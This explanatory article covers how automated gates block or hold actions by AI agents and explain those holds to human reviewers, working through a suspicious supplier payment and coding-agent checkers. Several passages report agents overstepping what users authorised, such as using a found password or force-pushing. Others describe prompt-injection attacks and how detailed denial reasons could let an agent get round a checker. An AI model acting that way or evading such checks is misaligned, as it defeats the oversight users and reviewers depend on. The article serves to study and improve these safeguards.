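# Explaining Why an Automated Action Was Blocked or Held, and How Human Reviewers Use the Explanation

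## What happens when an automated action is held

Software that acts for people often has to pass a check before its actions take effect. For example, a bank's fraud filter examines a transfer before the money leaves the account. An AI agent, a program in which a language model picks and carries out steps such as running commands or sending payments, goes through the same kind of check when it tries to delete files or reach an outside server. The check takes place at the gate, and the checker is the automated part that makes the decision there, using either a list of rules or a second model. The checker blocks an action by refusing it outright, or holds it by suspending it until a person, the reviewer, approves or refuses it.

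Holds are now common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found that 15 ask a person for approval while the agent is working. In payments, UK law has since 30 October 2024 let banks delay certain transfers when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The reviewer has seldom seen the steps that led to the action, so their decision depends a good deal on whether the system gives them a reason for the hold, a number, or only buttons to approve or reject it.

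### One payment at the gate

In a hypothetical case that leads to a hold, an AI agent that pays a company's bills proposes to pay a supplier's invoice for 18,400 euros. The invoice matches the purchase order and is below the agent's limit of 25,000 euros. But the supplier's bank details were changed two days ago in response to an email, and the company has no record of calling the supplier to confirm the new account.

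Business email compromise, a common fraud, looks exactly like this. A criminal takes over or imitates a business email account and diverts a payment that the company actually owes. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) reports 305,033 incidents and about 55.5 billion dollars of exposed losses between October 2013 and December 2023. The FBI puts losses for 2025 at 3 billion dollars. It advises verifying any change of account details through a second channel. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* adds that the caller should use a number the company already has, not one from the message, since a criminal who wrote the email will also have supplied the phone number.

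The payment is justified only if several claims are true. A claim's support is the independent record that shows it to be true. The purchase order supports the claim that the company owes the money, and the 25,000-euro limit supports the claim that the agent may pay this much. The only backing for the claim that the account belongs to the supplier is the email, which is itself in doubt. This claim fails because it lacks support, not because any known fact contradicts it. Since 9 October 2025, payers in the euro area can also have the payee's name checked against the account number, with the result "match", "close match", "no match" or "other", as the ECB describes it. A match would help here, but it would not be evidence that the supplier asked for the change.

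The gate now has three options. *Agentao* (2026), a software framework for running agents, treats the choice as a function of four inputs:

$$\text{decision} = D(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}, \text{policy})$$

The function takes the tool (in this case the payment tool), the arguments the agent passes to it (the amount and the account), the state of the current run, and the policy, which is the set of rules in force. It returns "allow", "deny" or "prompt", and "prompt" means the action is held.

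Designs differ in how they decide which actions to hold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies its refusal rules first, then its approval rules, and sends the remaining actions to a person. The rules sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Zhu and Wang's *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that checks claims instead. It denies an action when a claim contradicts a fact on the company's own servers, holds it when evidence is missing or uncertain, and allows it when everything matches. If several checks disagree, the strictest result applies.

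Under that rule, the gate holds the invoice. If someone had phoned the supplier and learned that it never changed banks, the gate would have blocked the payment. If a call on record had confirmed the account, all the claims would have matched, but the gate might still have held the payment, because Zhu and Wang send every action that uses a high-risk tool to a person. A hold therefore does not always mean that something is wrong, and a reviewer who cannot tell a routine hold from one with a failing claim will have trouble deciding either case.

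### While the action waits

Holding an action is more complicated than refusing it because the software must be able to resume it later. In OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption in place of the action and returns its saved state. The surrounding application approves or rejects the pending item, and the run then resumes from where it stopped. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, also saves the tool's name, the parameters and the risk assessment, so that the action that runs is the one the approver agreed to. In the meantime, the agent can do other work.

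A saved request can become outdated, though. If the supplier reports a hacked mailbox the day after the hold, an approval that restarts the old request would still send the money. Zhu and Wang therefore treat an approval as a new decision, so the gate loads the current facts and repeats its checks before anything runs. Their prototype stops at creating a draft, so they have not tested this step.

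The time allowed for review varies. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an expense-approval example waits up to seven days and then escalates to a manager, while another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out. The UK government's draft of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* requires a bank to end its delay of a payment by the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, and guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, also gives a limit of four business days. The bank is liable for charges and interest that the delay causes its customer, so holding a harmless payment can cost it money. Under the final text from HM Treasury (2024), the bank is liable whether or not the payment ever goes through.

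### The reviewer's two mistakes

The gate can let a harmful action through, called a missed action, or stop a harmless one, called a false hold. Reviewers can also make mistakes, by releasing a harmful action or refusing a harmless one. They can correct a false hold by approving the action, but they never see missed actions, so even perfect reviewers cannot correct those.

A measure of reviewers' mistakes needs to count both the fraudulent payments they release and the honest suppliers they keep waiting. If it counts only one, a reviewer can get a perfect score by refusing every payment or by approving every payment, depending on which mistake is counted.

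The two mistakes also rarely cost the same. Suppose that paying the invoice late costs the company 200 euros, that a fraudulent payment is gone for good, and that *p* is the probability of fraud. Approving then carries an expected loss of *p* × 18,400 euros, and refusing one of (1 − *p*) × 200 euros. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{200}{18{,}400 + 200} \approx 0.011$$

On these numbers, the reviewer should refuse whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 93. If the held action is a coding agent's test on a copy of some files, a wrong refusal could easily be worse than a wrong approval, because it wastes an afternoon while a wrong approval does little damage.

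In the invoice case, however, the reviewer can phone the supplier instead of guessing. The call takes a few minutes and may well settle who owns the account. Whether the reviewer thinks to call may depend on what the screen shows.

### Who reads the reason

The acting agent may receive the reason as well as the human reviewer, and it needs enough information to choose a different action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can decide on requests that would otherwise wait for a person (OpenAI calls this model a "reviewer"). According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a denial the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex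 found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

A detailed reason also shows the model how to get past the gate. Zhu and Wang therefore propose giving the model less detailed feedback than the auditor receives. OpenAI returns the reason to the model but limits the number of tries. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. Feedback also doesn't always help. When Zhu and Wang had four models describe proposed actions in a fixed format and then revise after feedback, 3 of 96 descriptions went from a wrong result to the expected one, and 8 went from the expected result to a wrong one. This test is narrower than what OpenAI's figure measures, because the models had to describe a given action correctly, not find a safer one, and they got feedback even when the first attempt was right.

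Reviewers need to know what the action would do and the reasons against it. Zhu and Wang suggest showing them the action with its amount and destination, the checks that passed, failed or could not run, whether the evidence is current, and the consequences of each available choice. They also want the screen to separate facts the gate has verified from the model's unverified statements. The list is sensible but untested, because their study had no human participants.

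An auditor checks weeks or months later whether the gate applied its rules correctly. To allow this, the record must contain the version of the rules, the result of each check, and a way to find the facts as they stood at the time. Zhu and Wang store digests, short fingerprints computed from the underlying documents, so that an auditor with access to the originals can rerun the rules without the log containing private text. OpenAI likewise keeps logs from its coding agents to explain their behaviour afterwards.

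The last person involved is the one affected by the hold, who may be the bank's customer or, in the invoice case, the supplier waiting for the money. The draft UK regulations require a bank to tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and any information or action the bank needs from the payer to decide. This last requirement is easy to overlook, but the person affected can often supply the missing support.

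The explanation for a hold needs different wording for different recipients. "No call-back record" is useful to the reviewer. But if the same words are sent in reply to the email that changed the supplier's bank details, a criminal might learn from them that the next step is to phone in and pose as the supplier.

### How many actions reach a person

The number of holds depends heavily on how the gate is set up. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where by default it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in April 2026:

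| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated checker | 720 |
| Approved by the checker | 713 |
| Denied by the checker | 7 |
| Denied, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, but only 3 did with the automated checker. OpenAI rounds this 240-fold reduction to "roughly 200x". A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry still goes through the checker.

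OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings. The data come from one company's own staff, mostly doing technical work, and an accounts department could hold a far larger share of its payments. The snapshot also doesn't show which decisions were right. Some of the 713 approvals may have let through actions that should have been stopped, and some of the 7 denials may have stopped harmless ones.

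Still, companies want fewer holds because there can be so many of them. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise some code can set off dozens of approval prompts. According to Trębacz and colleagues, users who tire of the prompts switch to a mode without restrictions or write rules so broad that the gate stops very little. They report that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Automating the easy approvals removes much of the pressure to do this. The few requests that still reach a person are then ones the checker has already turned down, and a bare yes-or-no prompt is not much help in deciding those.

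### Two messages for the same payment

A reviewer in the accounts department opens the held invoice. The system could show a risk score, such as "risk 0.82", that rates how suspicious the payment looks. Or it could name the claim that failed and the evidence that is missing, such as "account ownership not confirmed: no call-back record".

Naming the claim is appealing because it directs the reviewer to the phone call, but it might also narrow the reviewer's view. A reviewer who learns that a colleague did call but forgot to file the record may approve the payment immediately and overlook another problem that had raised the score. A score can draw on many weak signals that a short sentence couldn't convey, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check. Either message could make people more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. Which message leads to better decisions,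 and how could we tell?

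## Finding the claim that failed and the support that is missing

To display "account ownership not confirmed: no call-back record", the checker needs a list of the claims the payment depends on, a place to look up the support for each one, and a rule for what counts as support. The supplier's email is a record that mentions the new account, but it doesn't count as support because no company rule accepts an email as confirmation of who owns an account.

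The philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated these parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). A claim rests on data, and a general rule, called a warrant, justifies the step from the data to the claim. For the invoice, the claim is that the account belongs to the supplier, the data would be the record of a phone call, and the warrant is the company's rule that a call to a number already on file confirms an account. Engineers use a similar structure in assurance cases, which argue that a system is safe by dividing one large claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence.

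A claim can fail because a known fact contradicts it, or because the company lacks the data its own rule requires. A phone call can settle a claim that lacks data, but a contradicted claim usually means the payment should not go out.

### Turning the agent's reason into claims

An agent often attaches a reason to an action, such as "paying the overdue invoice as requested". This reason can sound right even when the money is going to the wrong account, and it can leave out the email that prompted the change. In Zhu and Wang's design, the gate's decision is therefore not based on such prose. The agent must also fill in a form that states the action's purpose, the tool, the policy rules that permit the action, the expected effect, the risk level, the agent's uncertainty, any untrusted material behind the action, and references to the evidence.

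Each entry on the form is a typed claim. Its value must come from a fixed list or follow a fixed format, so that software can compare it with a record. In one example, the form for a data export gives the operation as "export", names one collection, sets a maximum of 50 records and gives a download by the user as the destination. The agent may add a summary in its own words, but the summary cannot make the gate more lenient.

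The gate then loads its own facts from the server:

$$\mathcal{F} = (C, T, P, R, X_s, Q, H)$$

*C* is the intent certificate, a record of what the user's request permits. *T* is the official description of the tool, *P* is the current policy, and *R* is the set of tools the agent may choose from for this task. *X*ₛ records whether the agent has been reading untrusted material, such as an outside email. *Q* holds the results of any trial run before the action, and *H* is the audit log. The prototype looks up only the first five. The gate is not allowed to replace a missing fact with the agent's own statement.

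### Comparing the claims with the facts

The gate runs 18 checks, and each has one of four results:

| Result | Meaning | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The claim agrees with the server's fact | Allow |
| Soft | Something is uncertain or incomplete, or the form understates the risk | Review |
| Unknown | The server cannot supply the fact, or the form omits a required value | Review |
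| Hard | The claim contradicts a fact that is critical to the action | Deny |

Review is a hold and Deny is a block. The strictest result decides:

$$\text{decision} = \max\big(s(v_1), \dots, s(v_{18}),\, r(t)\big), \qquad \text{Allow} < \text{Review} < \text{Deny}$$

Here *v*₁ to *v*₁₈ are the results of the checks, and *s* maps each result to its effect in the table. The last term, *r*(*t*), is Review when the tool *t* is high-risk and Allow otherwise. The gate then takes a second maximum, over the decisions from the form, the ordinary permission system and any controls on the action's effects. A perfect form therefore cannot override the permission system's refusal of a payment.

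Amounts need more than a test of equality, because a form may state an upper limit. For these, Zhu and Wang require

$$\text{payload} \le \text{claim} \le \text{intent}$$

The payload is what the agent would send to the tool, in this case a payment of 18,400 euros. Suppose the intent certificate covers payments of up to 25,000 euros. A form that states "up to 20,000 euros" passes. The gate denies a form that states 15,000, because it understates the payment, and one that states 30,000, because it exceeds the authority the company gave. It denies both even though the payment itself is within the limit. The same condition applies to lists of data fields, with "is contained in" instead of "is at most".

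Some entries can count only against the action. If the agent declares high uncertainty, the gate holds the action, but declaring low uncertainty doesn't help it pass. Leaving the supplier's email off the form is worse than listing it. If the server has marked the email as untrusted material and the form doesn't mention it, the result is hard and the gate blocks the payment.

A missing fact affects only the checks that depend on it. If the policy database is offline and the form also names the wrong account, the gate still blocks the payment. Zhu and Wang also use separate reason codes for evidence missing from the form and facts the server cannot load. Both lead to a hold, but a reviewer should phone the supplier about missing evidence and the IT department about facts that cannot be loaded.

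The failed check also caused the decision to stop the payment, so its reason code faithfully explains that decision. The code does not explain why the agent proposed the payment. Rationales written by models address that question.

### What the tests of claim checking measured

Zhu and Wang tested the design on eight invented tasks, including creating an expense, deleting a record and exporting a collection. Each task had one correct version and 16 altered ones, which makes 136 scenarios. Of these, 96 contained a hard contradiction, such as the wrong tool or an outdated document, and 32 had a softer problem that called for a hold. They then removed parts of the gate to see what each part contributed:

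| What the gate checked | Contradictions allowed (of 96) | Softer problems allowed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Only that some reason was present | 60 (62.5%) | 20 (62.5%) |
| That the form was complete and well-formed | 55 (57.3%) | 5 (15.6%) |
| That the form agreed with the proposed action | 35 (36.5%) | 5 (15.6%) |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |

The 62.5% in the first row comes from the mix of tasks. A gate that only requires a reason accepts any text, so only the separate rule that sends high-risk tools to a person stopped any actions. Three of the eight tasks use such tools, and the other five make up the 62.5%.

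The third row matters more for the invoice. In those 35 cases the form and the action agreed, but they conflicted with something else, such as the user's request or the current policy. An agent deceived by a fraudulent email would produce the same pattern. It would truthfully report that it intends to pay the new account, and a gate that compares only the form with the payment would detect no mismatch.

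The zeros in the last row show only that the software does what its specification requires, because Zhu and Wang wrote the rules, the scenarios and the expected answers, and the expected answers follow from the rules. The zeros don't measure how much real fraud the gate would stop or how many honest suppliers it would keep waiting. The evidence on false holds is especially limited because only eight scenarios were free of problems. The gate allowed five of them and held the three that its own rules send to a person.

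In a second test, Zhu and Wang used 12 attack proposals from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which text hidden in a document is meant to redirect an agent. Every version of the gate stopped all 12, because the banking tools were high-risk and their use at least required human review. With the full set of checks, the gate blocked each proposal instead of holding it, because the proposal contradicted the user's task. The checks stopped no additional attacks, but they would have spared reviewers 12 decisions and given a definite reason for each refusal.

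The agent also has to fill in the form correctly. Zhu and Wang gave four language models all the necessary facts and had each one make 24 first attempts. GPT-OSS and Qwen reached the expected decision every time. DeepSeek did so in all 16 of its replies, but its other eight calls failed. Nemotron did so in only 7 of 24 attempts, and most of its failures occurred because software could not read its forms. No attempt led the gate to allow an action it should have denied. But an unreadable form normally produces a hold, so a company with a weak model could send its reviewers many payments that were held only because their forms were unreadable.

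None of these tests involved people, so they don't show whether a reviewer would understand "destination mismatch" or act on it correctly. Both authors work with Accentrust, the company behind the open software that the design extends. They have not released the code or the detailed results.

### Computing what would release the action

A failed check doesn't always show how to fix the problem it identifies. Access-control researchers, who study how software decides who may open a file, have studied this problem for longer. *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) points out that when a system grants a request, its proof already explains the decision: Alice can read the file because she is an employee and belongs to workgroup 23. When the system refuses, the proof is unfinished and doesn't contain enough information to show what would complete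 it.

Their solution is abduction, which works backwards from a desired conclusion to the facts that would produce it. Given a policy 𝒫 and a request *q*, the program looks for sets of additional facts *A* such that

$$\mathcal{P} \cup A \vdash q$$

The request follows from the policy once someone adds the facts in *A*. The program starts with the request and finds every rule that could grant it. It turns the conditions of each rule into new goals and tries to match them with known facts. If a condition has no match, the program may assume it and add it to a list. Once no goals are left, the list is one possible answer.

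Many of these answers are useless because they include unnecessary facts. If Alice needs to show membership of workgroup 23, then showing membership and a driving licence would also work. The program discards any answer that merely adds facts to another. The remaining answers are minimal sets, and there can be several. Becker and Nanz give the example of a folder open to employees in workgroup 23 and to managers. Alice logs in as an employee but forgets to submit proof of her workgroup. The system can report that it would have granted access if she had shown that she was a member of the workgroup or a manager, instead of just "access denied".

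The search does not always end. If anyone with access to a file may pass that access on, Alice could get it from someone who has it, who could have got it from someone else, and so on without limit. Becker and Nanz suggest returning the simplest answers first or setting a maximum number of missing facts. They also describe a test that warns in advance when a policy might cause an endless search.

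The answer can also go to software before a person. In *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering* (2009), Becker, Mackay and Dillaway use abduction to specify the missing credentials, and the system then collects them from their providers in a single pass. A payment gate could do the same with a payee-name check and involve a reviewer only for support that software cannot fetch.

### The invoice under both methods

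Zhu and Wang's published set of checks has no check for account ownership. The closest is the destination check, which compares the form, the payment and the destination that the intent certificate permits. A company could require someone to confirm the supplier's new account by phone before adding it to the certificate. Without that confirmation, the gate would have no approved destination to compare with, so the result would be unknown and the gate would hold the payment.

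Suppose the bank's records name a different business as the account holder. The claim that the account belongs to the supplier then contradicts a fact from an independent source. If the company treats the bank's answer as critical, the result is hard and the gate blocks the payment. A "close match" probably deserves a hold instead, since businesses often trade under names other than their registered ones.

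For the missing support, the company's policy could look like this, with *i* standing for the invoice:

```
mayPay(i)    ← owed(i), withinLimit(i), confirmed(i)
confirmed(i) ← callBack(i)
confirmed(i) ← bankLetter(i)
```

The company may pay an invoice if it owes the money, the amount is within the agent's limit, and someone has confirmed the invoice's account. Confirmation can come from a recorded call to a number already on file, or from a letter that the supplier's bank sends directly. Known facts match the first two conditions but not the third, so the program tries both rules for confirmation and returns two answers, {callBack(i)} and {bankLetter(i)}. It discards the answer that contains both, because either would be enough.

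The company has to choose which facts the program may assume. If the program could assume "confirmed", it would report that the payment could go out once the account was confirmed, which is true but unhelpful. Becker and Nanz leave this choice to the designer and allow certain conditions to be excluded. For payments, the program should be allowed to assume only facts that someone outside the acting system can establish.

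Abduction also has a blind spot that the claim check covers. Becker and Nanz work with policies that have no "not", so additional facts can only add permissions. Under the rules above, a recorded call-back would release the payment even if the bank named another holder, because nothing in the rules counts against it. The gate should therefore look for contradictions first and compute the missing support only if it finds none. In the invoice case this gives four outcomes:

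| What the records contain | Ownership claim | Gate | What would release the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call-back record | Unsupported | Hold | A recorded call-back, or a letter from the supplier's bank |
| The call log is offline | Unknown | Hold | Access to the log, a new call, or the bank's letter |
| The bank names another holder | Contradicted | Block | Nothing for this account; a payment to a different account is a new action |
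| A recorded call and a matching name | Supported | Allow, or a routine hold | Nothing further, or a reviewer's approval |

The company could also avoid the problem by paying the supplier's old account, if that account is still open. But that would be a different payment, so the gate would have to check it from the beginning. Showing this option separately from the missing evidence keeps the screen from presenting a change to the payment as evidence for the original one.

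### A product that reports the missing conditions

Amazon sells a related kind of check. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, compare a model's answer with rules that a company has extracted from its own documents, such as a staff handbook. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service works in two steps. Several language models first translate the text into logic, which separates the premises (what the text takes as given) from the claims. A solver, a program that does exact logical reasoning, then tests the claims against the rules. Each finding falls into one of seven categories:

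| Finding | Meaning | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the claims | The supporting rules and an example in which the claims are true |
| INVALID | The claims violate the rules | The contradicting rules |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims could be true or false | One example of each |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or the rules themselves conflict | The conflicting rules, where there are any |
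| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagree about what the text means | Up to two interpretations |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text exceeds what the service can process | No details |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text has no counterpart in the policy | No details |

The SATISFIABLE category covers claims with missing support. AWS recommends comparing the example in which the claim is true with the one in which it is false to find the missing conditions. The application can then ask the user about them.

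Suppose the invoice policy allows a payment exactly when someone has confirmed the account and no bank record lists another holder. An agent writes that the payment is allowed because the invoice matches the purchase order. The finding is SATISFIABLE. Both conditions hold in the example where the payment is allowed, and at least one fails in the example where it is not. If the agent also writes that the bank lists another holder, the finding becomes INVALID and includes the rule that the payment would break.

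Unlike Zhu and Wang's gate, Bedrock takes its premises from the text. If the agent writes "the supplier confirmed the account by phone", the translation records the confirmation as a premise, and the finding may well be VALID even if nobody called. A VALID finding means that the conclusion follows from the text and the rules, but the solver doesn't check whether the text is true. An application that controls payments would have to replace such premises with the company's own records.

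AWS acknowledges that translation, the first step, may contain errors, and it measures confidence by the share of models that arrive at the same meaning. A company can require more agreement, but more findings will then be ambiguous. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as more severe than a violated rule, while Zhu and Wang's gate ranks a contradiction above anything unclear. If a payment gate copied AWS's overall result without the individual findings, an unclear sentence elsewhere in the text could hide a definite violation.

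### From a failed check to a sentence

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes how to turn a reason code into a written explanation without a language model. The system evaluates agents after a test rather than stopping live actions, but it also ends with PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. Software writes each explanation by filling in one of 36 templates with the claim, the counts and the evidence. A second program can generate the explanation again from the same values and reject the record if the two versions differ.

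One of his examples is a credit-underwriting agent that received a fake "system notice" inside a user's message. The notice contained an instruction to export data to an outside email address, and the agent made the tool call. The explanation of the BLOCK gives three decisive conditions and identifies the claim and the conversation turn where the breach occurred. It mentions 11 other conditions only to state that they did not change the outcome.

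The sentence relies on a rule about which evidence can prove which claims. The receipt for the tool call proves that the agent acted. The user's message can only serve as context, because it shows only what someone asked for. The supplier's email in the invoice case is also only context, since it shows that someone asked for a new account but doesn't prove who owns it.

Under this rule, a panel of language models had cited nothing admissible for 49 of the 243 claims about the credit agent. For 43 of them, the panel relied on a quotation that appeared nowhere in the sources, and for the other six it relied only on the user's own message. Bousetouane lets such a panel recommend a REVIEW, but never a BLOCK on its own, however strongly its members agree. A payment system could adopt the same limit for any claim that only a model has judged.

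The templates make explanations consistent but not always clear. The sample explanation contains labels such as "eio.cap.proven-critical-breach", which an accounts clerk is unlikely to understand. Bousetouane, whose company maintains the system, does not report testing the explanations with readers. He also states that verifying a record does not establish that its proven claims are true, because the archive behind them can be wrong.

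### Wrong facts, missing rules and too many failures

The same problem affects a payment gate. If a clerk believed the email and entered the new account in the supplier file, a check that compares the account on the payment with the company's own records will return a match. Zhu and Wang assume that the server's facts are correct, and their guarantee does not cover compromised sources. They also warn that a verified record may make a reviewer more confident when the underlying facts are wrong.

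The company can reduce this risk by storing the source of each fact with it. An account number that came from an email two days ago is no better supported than the email, even if it is now in an official database. The same applies to a call-back record, so the clerk should have to enter the number they dialled and where they found it.

A policy can also leave out the real danger. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that proof of sufficient credentials does not show that anyone identified and checked every mandatory restriction. As a remedy, it describes having the company declare in advance which sources must be consulted, so that a missing answer is not overlooked because one chain of permissions succeeded. For the invoice, the list might include the supplier file, the call log and the bank's name check. AWS gives the example of the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I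 have a fake doctor's note", which might pass as VALID if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The word "fake" would then probably be among the parts that the service could not translate, which AWS advises treating as a warning.

A gate should therefore separate "no rule covers this" from "a rule covers this and its conditions are not met". *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) makes this distinction for policy writers by determining whether any rule about an action exists and, if so, why it does not apply. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) describes four possible outcomes for a request in XACML, an industrial standard for access rules: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. A missing rule and a rule whose conditions are not met can both end in NotApplicable, so these outcomes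 are too coarse to separate the two cases.

Abduction can find some of these gaps before any money moves. Becker and Nanz tested a health-records policy meant to keep patients from reading their own psychiatric notes. They had the program list every set of facts that would let a patient read them. In one, the patient was also a clinician and a certified psychiatrist, and had consented to being their own patient. A company could run the same search for payments to accounts less than a week old. If the results showed that a manager's approval was sufficient on its own, the company would know that a payment could go through without a call to the supplier. The search only covers dangers that the policy has terms for, so it would not have caught the fake doctor's note.

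Explanations become harder to use when many claims fail together. If an invoice has three unsupported claims, and two different records could support each one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal ways to release the payment. A list of the three claims with two options each contains the same information as a list of all eight combinations and is easier to read. Contradictions should come first, because the payment would stay blocked even if a reviewer collected all the other records.

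*EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) gives some idea of how long these lists can get. It computes which changes to a person's attributes, such as role or department, would turn a denial into a permission. Each change has a difficulty score, so the program can prefer easier ones. On a small set of healthcare rules, the easiest solutions needed one change on average. On a larger artificial set, the average ranged from about four to almost eight, depending on how the program arranged and searched the rules. The paper didn't test how people use the output, so it is unclear how many missing items a person can handle.

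Their worked example also shows that a change can satisfy a rule and still be bad advice. A rule admits managers in the HR department with low clearance, and the system turns away a manager whose clearance is medium. One of the search methods suggests lowering her clearance, but the rule is more likely to be badly written. Reviewers need to see which evidence is missing, and changes that would only alter the result are better left to the people who maintain the rules.

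Companies also can't always reveal every rule. *Information Flow in Credential Systems* (Becker, 2010) describes probing attacks that let an adversary infer confidential facts in a policy, and an exact list of missing support makes such probing easier. But hiding rules can leave some denials unexplained. When Chowdary and Sural excluded any explanation that involved a hidden condition, their program could explain every denial on one artificial data set with 80% of the conditions visible, 53% with half visible, and none with 30% or fewer visible. The gate can compute the full list once and filter it separately for each recipient.

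## Reasons written by a language model

The invoice rules work because every payment has the same few parts. A coding agent can propose almost any command, including a script it has just written, and nobody can list in advance the claims each command depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use a second language model to check their coding agents' actions. This model reads the proposed action and part of the conversation, decides whether the action may run, and can write a rationale.

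A model's rationale can describe situations that no template covers. But it may not match what produced the decision, because the model composes it, whereas a reason code comes from the check that failed. Nearly all the published figures on these two checkers come from Anthropic and OpenAI, reporting on their own products.

### Two passes over the same action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode, in which a checker gives the approvals that a user would otherwise give. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported its launch on 24 March 2026. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode since 14 August.

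Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Fixed rules allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without involving the checker. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through up to two passes:

1. The model gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. It writes no reason. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
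2. If the first pass flags the action, the model gets the same input again, but the final instruction now asks for careful reasoning before the decision. This decision is final.

An action that clears the first pass leaves no rationale for an auditor to read. A rationale from the second pass doesn't explain why the first pass flagged the action.

The prompt instructs the model to look for a matching block rule, then for an exception, and then for evidence that the user wanted the action. More than twenty default block rules cover actions such as destroying data, disabling logs and running code from unknown sources. The model has to judge what an action would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to consider what the script contains.

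### What the checker receives

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already implicitly approved the action. Zhu and Wang's gate is less strict, letting the agent add a summary but ignoring it when deciding. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions.

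Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the checker also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it performed worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker's input doesn't show whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

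For the held invoice, the checker would receive an instruction such as "pay this week's invoices" and a payment call with an account number. It wouldn't receive the email that changed the account, because the agent read that email through a tool. The checker might still block the payment because the user never named the account, but its rationale couldn't mention the email or the missing call-back, since it had no information about either.

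Anthropic has since given the checker more facts that don't depend on the agent's account. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that before a command that would discard unsaved work, the software looks up whether there is any and gives the checker the result. The checker also receives information on whether code is going to a public or private location. After changes of this kind, its miss rate on artificial attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety firm, fell from 12% to 7%. Developers can also add their own context, so a company could have its software report that the call log contains no call-back.

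### Fewer false holds and more missed actions

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The second contained overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised, such as using a password it happened to find.

| Test set | What the figure counts | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Harmless actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
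| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 actions were harmless, the second pass reduced false holds from about 850 to about 40. But it also released harmful actions that the first pass had caught, which raised the miss rate for overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The first pass had therefore flagged about six in ten of the overeager actions that the checker finally missed, and the model approved them after reasoning about them.

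The 17% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to only about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls the result a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who examine every action carefully.

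### An error about one claim

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger, such as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project. But it wrongly accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), without mentioning a force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

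In simplified form, the checker's rule for an action *a* is

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \neg\,\text{dangerous}(a)\ \lor\ \text{authorised}(a)$$

The checker correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly accepted the claim "the user authorised this". In Toulmin's terms, the data were real, since the user did write the message, but the warrant linking the message to the claim was too loose. Under that warrant, consent to a goal counted as consent to any way of reaching it. A stricter warrant would require the message to name the action and its target, to cover the harmful effect, and to still be in force.

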